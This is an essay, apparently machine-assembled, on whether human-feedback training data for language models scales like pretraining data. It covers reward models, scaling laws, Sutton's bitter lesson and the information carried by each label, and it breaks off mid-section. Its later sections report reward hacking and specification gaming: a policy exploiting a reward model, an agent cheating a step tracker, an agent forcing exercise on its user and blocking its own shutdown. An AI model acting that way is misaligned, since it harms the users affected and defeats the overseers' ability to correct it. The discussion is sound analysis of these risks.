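# Whether human feedback data scales like other training signals in machine learning

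## Training on human comparisons, and what it means for a signal to scale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine-learning model on people's judgements of its output. In the usual form, a person reads two answers from a language model and picks the better one. A second network learns to predict these choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. Researchers first tried the idea on control problems, then on summaries and on following instructions, and it became famous with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022. RLHF suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as replying tactfully, because most people can still say which of two replies they would rather get.

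In pretraining, the earlier stage in which a language model learns to predict text from the web, adding data and computation reduces the error by an amount that engineers can calculate beforehand. That predictability made pretraining worth enormous investment. It is far less clear that human feedback brings similarly predictable improvements. If it does, a laboratory can budget for feedback as it budgets for chips. Otherwise, feedback looks more like the hand-supplied human knowledge that Richard Sutton, in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", expected general, computation-hungry methods to outgrow. The answer depends on what training does with a single judgement and on which of several properties people mean by "scales".

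### From a pair of responses to a trained policy

RLHF needs a model that can already answer, but a freshly pretrained network only continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a large base model that completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of unrelated web page. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers, teaches the network to reply. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, needed roughly 10,000 examples for this. The resulting model is called the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here an action is a whole response.

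The next step is to collect comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response reads "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so the user should check. The annotator, the person judging the responses, preferred the second. The training data includes the prompt, the two responses and a label recording the choice, but not the reason for it. Accuracy, caution and length could each explain this label.

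That example is easy. Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* describes the harder, more typical job of reading two coherent, multi-paragraph answers and choosing between them, mostly on style. People often disagree on such comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI researchers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Because people disagree, a model trained on these labels has to predict the probability that a person will prefer one answer over the other.

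The reward model does this. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with the last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, a score $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, links scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

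The chance that an annotator prefers the first response depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores. If they score 1.0 and 0.0, that chance is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and scores of 8.0 and 7.0 give the same 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. As Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a score, so a score of 4.2 is meaningful only relative to another score.

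Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded labels come out as probable as possible. For one comparison, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With scores of 1.0 and 0.0, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every comparison. A wrong prediction therefore raises the loss by more than a correct one lowers it, which stops the scores from drifting apart indefinitely. If people pick one response 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when its score is about 1.0 higher than the other's, so the size of the gap reflects how much people agree. Giving each response a single score also assumes that all responses to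 a prompt can be ranked from worse to better. Lambert counts this assumption among the places where theory and practice differ, since measured preferences can be circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) and a single number can at best summarize several kinds of quality.

Then the language model itself trains. It generates responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (classically proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts the parameters in small steps so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective has a second term:

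$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. To compute it, we sample responses from the current policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is zero if the policy has not moved. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. With $\beta = 0.1$, a response that scores 1.0 but is ten times likelier than under the reference policy loses $0.1 \times \ln 10$, about 0.23, leaving 0.77.

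Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are reliable only for such responses. If the policy moves further away, the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. RLHF therefore reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce, however rarely. At $\beta = 1$, one extra point of score multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by about 2.7. At $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so using a small $\beta$ means trusting the reward model heavily.

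Best-of-N sampling also uses a reward model, but without reinforcement learning. The policy draws N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, and it moves the computation from training to answering. Experimenters like the method because they can optimize harder against the reward model just by raising N.

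RLHF is now one of several methods used in the later stages of training. Lambert places it between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, a million preference pairs and about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Recipes from 2026 often then merge several specialist models into one.

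### What pretraining engineers mean by a scaling law

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from the amount of data, parameters or computation. The best-known ones come from pretraining, where performance means the loss: how improbable the model found the text that actually came next, averaged over many tokens (word fragments). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When data $D$ were the only limit, the loss followed

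$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

with $D_c$ a constant. Doubling the data multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.095}$, or 0.94, a cut of about 6%. Ten times the data cuts it by 20%. Halving it takes nearly 1,500 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still quotes the exponent and sums up its meaning as a few percent off the loss per doubling. Scaling in this sense was never cheap. Its value lay in regularity: the next doubling bought the same proportional cut as the last, so a laboratory could know the gain before paying for it.

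Later work revised both the advice and the formula. On Kaplan's figures, a laboratory with ten times the computation should make its model 5.5 times larger and its dataset only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that both should grow by the same factor, a little over three. They traced part of the discrepancy to Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of data look worse than it was. Their model, Chinchilla, used the same computation as Gopher with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

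Their formula also has a floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, and $\beta$ is the data exponent, unrelated to the $\beta$ in the RLHF objective. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model, because text is not fully predictable. Kaplan and colleagues had conceded that their curve must flatten somewhere, though they saw no sign of it. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* estimated $E$ at 1.69 and $\beta$ at 0.285. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published chart, refitted the equation to them, and got 1.82 and 0.366. The original optimiser had stopped too early and produced confidence intervals so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

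The exponents 0.095 and 0.366 do not contradict each other, since the first applies to the whole loss and the second only to the part above the floor. But even hundreds of runs in the best-studied part of the field left room for a large error in the exponent, and fits for human feedback rest on far fewer runs. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has settled why the loss follows a power law, so there is also no agreed theory to check a fit against.

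### Three shapes of curve

Curves that all rise with data can imply very different gains from collecting more. The quickest way to tell them apart is to check how much performance improves with ten times more data, and then with ten times more again.

Under a power law, each tenfold increase removes the same fraction of the loss, while under a logarithmic curve it adds the same number of points. Stiennon and colleagues found something like a logarithmic curve for reward models, where each doubling of the comparisons raised accuracy in predicting people's choices by about 1.1 percentage points, or about 3.7 points per tenfold increase. Under a saturating curve, each tenfold increase closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to a limit, so the gains shrink towards zero. The Chinchilla formula saturates, and more recent work such as *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally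 Trained Neural Networks* (2025) also includes a floor on the loss in its fits.

| Shape | Worked case | First tenfold | Second tenfold | Third tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | Pretraining loss, Kaplan and colleagues | −20% | −20% | −20% |
| Logarithmic | Reward-model accuracy, Stiennon and colleagues | +3.7 points | +3.7 points | +3.7 points |
| Saturating | Pretraining loss from 10 billion tokens, very large model, Besiroglu and colleagues | −11% | −6% | −3% |

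The later columns extend each fit well past its data, which matters most for the logarithmic row. The summarisation experiment ran from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and over those three doublings all three shapes look like nearly the same line. A logarithmic rise in accuracy also cannot continue forever, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and in practice disagreement among annotators limits it to well below that. If the logarithmic fit did hold, ten more percentage points would require about nine more doublings, for a total of some 35 million comparisons.

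### Four tests

People who argue over whether human feedback scales are often talking about different things. Four questions separate them.

For human feedback to scale, results must improve predictably with more labels. Returns can diminish gradually, as they did in pretraining, provided that a fit on small datasets forecasts the result on large ones. Reward model accuracy and policy performance need separate curves, because a reward model can grow more accurate without the policy getting any better.

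With a fixed set of labels, more computation can go into a larger reward model, a larger policy, longer optimisation or a higher N in best-of-N, and these can have different effects. In the summarisation experiments, doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points of accuracy, more than doubling the number of comparisons did, whereas optimising harder against a fixed reward model eventually made the summaries worse. The comparable case in pretraining is training repeatedly on the same text, where *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that the loss still falls predictably.

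*Supply* concerns whether the number of labels can grow as computation gets cheaper. Cheaper chips do not shorten the time a person needs to read two answers. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons from a project whose training set took thousands of hours of annotators' work and a good deal of the researchers' own time. A signal with excellent returns can still fail on supply if nobody can afford the next doubling of labels.

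The *ceiling* test is whether the trained model can exceed the judgement of the people who label its data. In the same experiments, people preferred the summaries of the 6.7-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. The policy had surpassed people at writing summaries but not at judging them, since human judges decided which summaries were better. RLHF works because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The ceiling starts to matter on tasks where annotators can no longer tell which answer is right.

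A signal can pass some of these tests and fail others. Pretraining text has the best-documented returns in the field, but its supply is doubtful. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* cites a 2022 estimate that high-quality English text would run out by 2024 if the trend of the time continued. Human preferences can be in ample supply but bring returns only on some evaluations. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoided the cost of annotation by turning votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange into about 15 million comparisons, over 200 times the number in the summarisation dataset, and used them to train reward models of up to 72 billion parameters. The loss fell as a power law on evaluations that hide flaws in plausible answers, but the additional comparisons produced no trend on evaluations of subjective preference.

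## Is human feedback learning from data or built-in human knowledge?

Supporters and critics of RLHF both appeal to Sutton's bitter lesson. Supporters point out that a network learns what makes a good answer from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules. Critics reply that every one of those examples comes from a person's judgment. Both descriptions are accurate, but the two sides disagree about what kind of human knowledge Sutton meant and what an annotator contributes by choosing one response over another.

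### What Sutton expected to plateau

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, describes a pattern that recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their knowledge of a domain into a program. This is satisfying and improves the program at once, but the program then stops improving, and a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes it. Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as though they will always have the amount they have now. He names search, which means trying out many possible continuations, and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

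Sutton's first example is chess. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had spent years encoding human understanding of the game. Some 20 years later, the winning Go programs combined search with self-play. They played against themselves to learn a value function, which estimates how well a position will eventually turn out. According to Sutton, all the earlier work on capturing human Go knowledge proved irrelevant, or worse.

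Sutton's chess example also involved built-in human knowledge. In notes on the essay, the writer Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 program, examined about 200 million positions a second but evaluated them using some 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature, which was critical in one of the games against Kasparov, gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by its own side's pawn if that pawn could capture an enemy pawn. AlphaZero, a later program from DeepMind, learned from only the rules and self-play, without such features. Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also complains that Sutton's word "ultimately" gives no time scale. A method can be the right choice for a decade even if Sutton expects it to lose eventually.

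The rule about rooks is part of a solution to chess. Checkmate also came from people, but nobody counts it as built-in knowledge, because it only defines the goal. Sutton said in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, "The reward function is arbitrary." In chess the reward is for winning, and for a squirrel it may involve nuts. The knowledge that plateaus is therefore knowledge of how to reach a goal. Whether the lesson counts against RLHF depends on whether annotators supply goals or solutions.

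### A goal learned from examples

Reinforcement learning used to need a reward function written by a programmer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addressed tasks for which nobody knows how to write one. To train a robot to scramble an egg, for example, a programmer would need a formula that turns the robot's sensor readings into a high score when the egg is well scrambled. A simple formula that roughly fits the task often rewards unintended behavior. The paper replaced the formula with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better one, usually within three to five seconds. The reward model and the policy were trained at the same time, and the clips showed the policy's own attempts.

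A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback, or roughly 700 to 1,200 comparisons at the contractors' pace. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. The computational argument for RLHF is that people put time into the reward model once, and the policy can then practise against it for as long as compute is available.

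The contractors could recognise a backflip without knowing which joints the robot should move, and few people could have demonstrated one by controlling the joints of such an unfamiliar body. Their labels described the goal and reinforcement learning found the solution, much as people define checkmate and leave a program to work out how to reach it. Sutton told Patel that language models try to get by "without having a goal or a sense of better or worse". That fairly describes a pretrained model, but a reward model adds a sense of better or worse.

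Sutton's own examples of success also include learning from human labels. He credits progress in speech recognition to statistical methods and then to deep learning on "huge training sets", which in that field were largely recordings that people had transcribed. Transcripts count as data rather than a hand-built theory of phonemes, and preference comparisons seem to as well. Tact is a domain where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically, and Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, whom Nielsen quotes, suggested that the lesson applies more in such domains.

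The 2017 experiments also hint that human labels convey how to reach a goal as well as what the goal is. On some tasks, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the environment's real reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that people may provide a "better-shaped reward", meaning one that gives credit for progress along the way. An annotator who prefers a clip because the robot looks about to succeed is passing on an opinion about how to succeed. Such opinions helped here, but Deep Blue's 8,000 features also encoded human opinions about which chess positions lead to a win.

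### Judging before the outcome is known

Six years after the essay, Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, applied its argument directly to RLHF in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert rates the advice, lesson or experiment that an agent proposes before anyone knows what it leads to. They write that this "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover a strategy that its raters undervalue.

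The Bradley–Terry model supports them. If strategy A works better than strategy B but annotators see it as one point worse, they will choose B 73% of the time. Collecting ten times as many labels would average out random disagreement and measure that 73% more precisely, but it wouldn't correct the mistake the annotators share. Silver and Sutton illustrate the danger with an agent trained on the thinking and expert answers of 1,000 years ago, which might have explained physics in theistic terms however well it learned from them.

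Chess shows how such a mistake could arise. Sutton told Patel he was impressed that AlphaZero would sacrifice material for a positional advantage and wait a long time to benefit from it. Annotators comparing positions just after the sacrifice might well prefer the side with more pieces. AlphaZero could learn otherwise because it played its games to the end and learned from the results. In reinforcement learning terms, the annotator stands in for a value function, and Silver and Sutton say as much about RLHF. Deep Blue's programmers wrote its evaluation of positions by hand, AlphaZero learned its own from results, and RLHF learns one from human opinion.

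They want grounded rewards instead, meaning signals from the environment after the agent has acted, such as resting heart rate for a health assistant, exam results for a language tutor, or measured strength for a new material. Their leading example is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which Fortune (2026) lists among several start-ups pursuing systems that learn continuously.

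Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a related argument in August 2024 in *RLHF is just barely RL*. He imagines using RLHF to train AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players. Labellers would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would learn to imitate their "vibe check", and the policy would learn to reach positions that the reward model scores highly. Karpathy expects this would produce nothing interesting, partly because the labellers' impressions could be wrong about who is winning. He is more concerned about overoptimisation, because the policy would soon find positions that score highly by accident. In language models, he says, the result can be a response such as "The the the the the the" with an excellent score. Engineers therefore stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

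These problems have different causes. If the annotators are wrong, a better reward model only reproduces their error more faithfully. An accidental high score is a fault in the network, and any learned reward can have it, wherever the data came from. Human feedback makes this fault more laborious to correct. AlphaGo could get a correct result by playing another game, which took only computation, whereas an RLHF engineer has to send the strange new responses back to annotators. Christiano and colleagues kept collecting labels throughout training and found that this stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. Karpathy is less hopeful for language models, where he expects each round of corrections to leave other bad responses for the optimiser to find.

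The Go analogy also depends on the labellers' opinions being about a matter of fact, namely who wins. Karpathy himself asks how anyone would give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. In 2024 he thought nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. In a December 2025 review quoted by Willison (2025), he described training on automatically verifiable rewards as a major new stage of development. His examples were mathematics and code puzzles, which do not show how to reward a summary or a joke objectively.

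### Whose knowledge the lesson covers

The researchers who hand-coded chess knowledge built their own understanding into their systems, whereas annotators supply their knowledge as data. Anna Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, thinks this distinction has let people misread the success of language models. She separates a soft reading of Sutton, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, from a hard reading, that scale is all anyone needs. She doubts that many researchers in her field seriously hold the hard reading. Even the soft reading leaves a loophole, because Sutton wrote about the knowledge of the people who build systems, not about knowledge in the training data. People are the only source of high-quality data for language models, so Rogers concludes that scaling has increased the dependence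 on human knowledge.

She traces the misreading to chess and Go. In a game, simulation produces data without human effort, the learner can choose where to explore, and every result is equally reliable. A person has to write each text, and its quality depends on the writer's incentives. Comparisons share those drawbacks, since each takes an annotator's time and its quality depends partly on what the annotator is paid for. Their one advantage over found text is that a laboratory can choose which pairs to send out, but choosing them well is harder than it sounds. Christiano and colleagues sent contractors the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this selection hurt performance.

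Programmers in the era of symbolic AI wrote hundreds of patterns by hand, and Rogers sees engineers today doing something similar when they sample hundreds of examples for each pattern to do well on chosen benchmarks. This comparison applies closely to RLHF. If a laboratory notices its model flattering users and orders 500 comparisons in which the less flattering answer wins, the model is formally learning from data, but in practice somebody has written a rule and paid to have it translated into examples. Comparisons collected on whatever users happen to ask are much less like a rule. The term "human feedback" covers both, so there is no single answer to whether it counts as built-in knowledge.

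Sutton has not settled the matter either. He told Patel that language models are clearly a way of using massive computation, but "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to supersede them. When Patel asked why a language model could not be the starting point for such a system, Sutton answered that nothing in principle prevents it, but that starting from human knowledge has always gone badly in practice, perhaps because people get attached to it. "Always" seems too strong, since AlphaProof began with human proofs. He also described the lesson as an empirical observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next 70 years.

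The wording least favorable to RLHF comes from Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, about Oak Lab, the company Sutton co-founded to build continually learning agents. Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, and says that algorithms should scale with computation "rather than scaling with human input". A reward model can score any number of responses without further human help, but improving it with more labels takes human input, and by that standard it makes no difference whether people provide the input as rules or as data.

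### What people can judge, report and want

Human feedback is limited by what annotators can recognise, which for backflips and poems is far above what they can do themselves. Karpathy criticises RLHF but calls it a net benefit, and his favourite reason is the same as Lambert's, that choosing is often easier than producing. An average labeller would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several. That is how OpenAI's summarisation model could surpass human writers. Silver and Sutton therefore overstate the case when they write that human-centred training stops agents from going beyond existing human knowledge, though their more careful claim, about strategies that raters undervalue, still holds. For a treatment plan, the gap between what annotators can recognise and what they can produce may be small, because a plan can look right for months before it turns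 out to be wrong.

Silver and Sutton still see a role for human feedback. They count a user's report of how a cake tasted, how tiring a workout was or how much a headache still hurts as a grounded reward, because it describes a consequence. They object to having an expert rate the recipe before anyone has baked it. By that standard, some ordinary RLHF labels are better grounded than their essay implies. An annotator who compares two jokes has read both and so has experienced most of their effect, although the annotator is usually not the person who asked for the joke. An annotator who compares two pieces of medical advice is predicting their effects. How well grounded the labels are therefore varies from prompt to prompt within a single dataset.

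Reports of consequences are slower to collect, though. Christiano's contractors judged a pair in seconds, while a headache may take hours to respond to a drug. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from physical experience can go no faster than events in the world, and suggest that this may usefully slow AI's self-improvement. Replacing predictions with reports therefore raises the limit on what a model can learn from feedback but reduces the supply of training data.

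Some goals are facts about people. Only the reader can tell us whether a reply was tactful or whether a summary left out what they cared about. Rogers concludes that dependence on people is unavoidable wherever human knowledge is a large part of what a system has to model. She adds that the need never ends, because the world keeps changing and there are always more rare cases. Sutton makes a similar point when he rejects synthetic data in the interview with Sequoia Capital. He argues that nobody can synthesise what is going on in other people's minds, "and other people's minds matter to us". He wants an agent to learn about people by dealing with them, while Rogers would rather acknowledge and reward those who contribute knowledge. Both would get the information from people, but they disagree over whether people should contribute to a dataset or be part of the world in which the agent acts.

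Training needs some human signal, but that does not show how much. Silver and Sutton sketch a system in which a user asks for something like better fitness, a reward network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a score, and the user's satisfaction corrects the network over time. They hope that a little human data will support a lot of autonomous learning. The design resembles the system Christiano and colleagues built in 2017, in which a small amount of human feedback shaped a learned reward and the machine practised against it. The main difference is that Silver and Sutton's reward network also receives data about what happened in the world.

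### Measured rewards can mislead too

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future systems will learn mainly from experience, but he objects to the proposed rewards. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) points out that "steps taken" may mean steps that a wearable tracker registers, so an agent could earn more reward by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker. Worse, a capable agent rewarded for its user's heart rate, sleep and steps could do best by forcing the user to exercise forever and preventing anyone from switching the agent off. Byrnes calls this specification gaming, which means that the reward function rewards behaviour its programmer did not want. He cites a boat-racing program that scored points by spinning in circles while on fire.

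Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this. They propose modifying the reward function whenever people show signs of concern, but concede that this guarantees nothing. Byrnes replies that such corrections work only until an agent can foresee them and plan around them. He argues that letting users adjust the mixture of signals does not help either if an agent can game every signal in it. His forced-exercise scenario involves agents that can outwit their programmers, and he supports it by argument rather than experiment. The paint shaker example requires much less ability, and the racing boat shows that even simple programs can exploit a badly chosen score.

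Karpathy's complaint about proxies applies to heart rates as well as to human raters. A measured reward replaces the annotator's blind spots with those of whoever chose the measurement. Prejudgement has an advantage here, because an annotator shown a plan involving a paint shaker would reject it without waiting for the consequences. Rejecting plans in advance blocks good strategies that look bad, but also bad strategies that a sensor would reward.

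### Which test each argument bears on

Whether a label counts as data or as knowledge depends partly on how we define the terms. The arguments on either side are more useful as predictions about the four tests, because experiments can then provide evidence for or against them.

| Argument | Test | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| A network can learn the goal from examples (Christiano and colleagues) | Returns | Whether results improve predictably with more comparisons |
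| A few labels can direct a great deal of practice (Christiano and colleagues) | Computation | Gains from longer training on a fixed set of labels |
| Optimisation finds accidental high scores (Karpathy) | Computation | The point at which true quality stops rising with the score |
| Agents game measured rewards (Byrnes) | Computation | How often agents exploit automatic checks |
| People must keep producing the data (Rogers) | Supply | The cost of the next doubling of labels |
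| Raters undervalue some better strategies (Silver and Sutton) | Ceiling | Cases where outcomes contradict raters' choices |
| Choosing is easier than producing (Karpathy) | Ceiling | Whether policies outperform their annotators, and on which tasks |
| Users can report consequences (Silver and Sutton) | Ceiling and supply | Whether reports correct raters' errors, and how long they take to collect |

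This debate helps least with estimating the returns to more feedback. Sutton predicts that gains from built-in knowledge will plateau but doesn't say how quickly, and the case for learned rewards includes no estimate of how much the thousandth or millionth comparison adds. That depends first on how much information a reward model can get from a single comparison.

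## How much information one comparison carries

A label has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A set of 200,000 comparisons, about three times the size of the summarisation dataset, therefore holds at most 200,000 bits of human judgement, or 25 kilobytes. The prompts and responses take up far more space, but they don't record what anyone thought of them.

Pretraining text carries much more information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord calculates that a model can learn at most about 16 bits from each token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. Later in pretraining, the model can predict much of the text from context, so only about 3 bits per token are left to learn. At that rate, 200,000 labels at one bit each hold as much information as about 67,000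 tokens, roughly a short novel. Ord puts GPT-4's training data at about ten trillion tokens.

Even 3 bits per token is generous, because much of the loss that remains late in pretraining is unpredictable, as Dwarkesh Patel points out in his essay *bits per sample*. For example, the right ending for "Bob's favorite color is" depends on Bob. The floor of 1.69 in the Chinchilla formula is about 2.4 bits per token after converting from natural to binary logarithms, so perhaps only a fifth of the 3 bits can be learned. The pretraining text still carries tens of millions of times more information than the labels.

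### Pass/fail rewards are thin too

Ord's argument was about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, not RLHF. A pass-or-fail check also gives at most one bit, and only at the end of an episode (one complete attempt at a task). Ord estimates that episodes ran to more than 10,000 tokens for early reasoning models and more than a million for the hardest agent tasks of 2025. An annotator who compares two 500-token answers supplies at most one bit per thousand tokens, so human labels are the denser signal per token the policy generates.

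The totals are small as well. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, counts one bit per attempt. One of the company's runs used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which comes to about 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts, or about 660 kilobytes at one bit each. In the company's experiments, reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model worked as well when it trained only 3 million added parameters as when it trained all 8 billion, which makes sense if there is so little information to store.

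Patel adds that a result carries a full bit only if it is unpredictable. If a policy passes a fraction $p$ of the time, the average information per attempt is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass/fail result carries an average of 1 bit of information when the pass rate is 50%, but only 0.08 bits when it is 1%. Comparisons largely avoid this problem. When both responses come from the same policy, each is equally likely to win before the annotator sees them, however weak the policy is, and the annotator can often tell which of two failed responses is better.

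A little information can still change a model a lot. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that most bits in pretraining are about incidental details of wording, whereas every bit of reward is about success at the task. On this account, reinforcement learning works only when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour. One reliable bit halves a set of candidates, so 20 bits are enough to pick one out of a million. The argument extends to reward models, which start as copies of a language model that can already distinguish a polite reply from a rude one. But the essay assumes a perfectly specified reward, which annotators don't provide because they make mistakes.

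### What mistakes cost

Suppose that one response in every pair really is better, and that two annotators each pick it with probability $q$, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$A = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

The OpenAI researchers who compared summaries agreed with each other 73% of the time, which implies that each was right about 84% of the time. A label then carries $1 - H(0.84)$, or about 0.36 bits. Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of 75% and about 0.20 bits per label. At these rates, the 25 kilobytes shrink to 9 and 5 kilobytes, respectively.

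People often disagree about which of two responses is better. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who labelled none of it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports only about 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers, who had mostly used their own intuitions about what was helpful.

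Annotator agreement varies just as much in newer datasets. For *TaP* (2025), annotators compared responses from two different language models on 300 prompts and agreed almost 80% of the time. They could declare a tie, so the two-outcome formula doesn't apply. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time.

| Who compared | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
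|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's separate group (Ouyang and colleagues) | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT's training annotators (Ouyang and colleagues) | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
| Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers (Bai and colleagues) | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| Judges of persuasive arguments (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 56.0% | 67% | 0.09 |

The last two columns depend on the assumption that everyone errs equally often, which is doubtful for the Anthropic figure. If the researchers were right 84% of the time, the crowdworkers, who supplied the training labels, were right only 69% of the time, and each of their labels carried about 0.11 bits.

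Labeling mistakes also limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If 16% of the test labels are wrong, even a model that always picks the better response will have a measured accuracy of at most 84%. Having several annotators vote on each test pair would raise this cap, to about 93% with three votes.

The cap can be lower if some pairs are harder than others. Suppose that annotators always choose correctly on 46% of pairs and choose at random on the other 54%. They would again agree 73% of the time, on all the clear pairs and half of the close ones, but a perfect reward model would also match only 73% of their labels. InstructGPT's reward models matched 72.4% of the choices made by the annotators whose labels they had trained on. We can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether that is nearly 12 points below the cap, almost at it, or somewhere in between.

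### Close pairs and the size of a gap

A reward model has to learn how much better one response is, as well as which one is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if annotators choose the first response with probability $p$, the information that one label gives about the score gap is

$$I = p(1-p)$$

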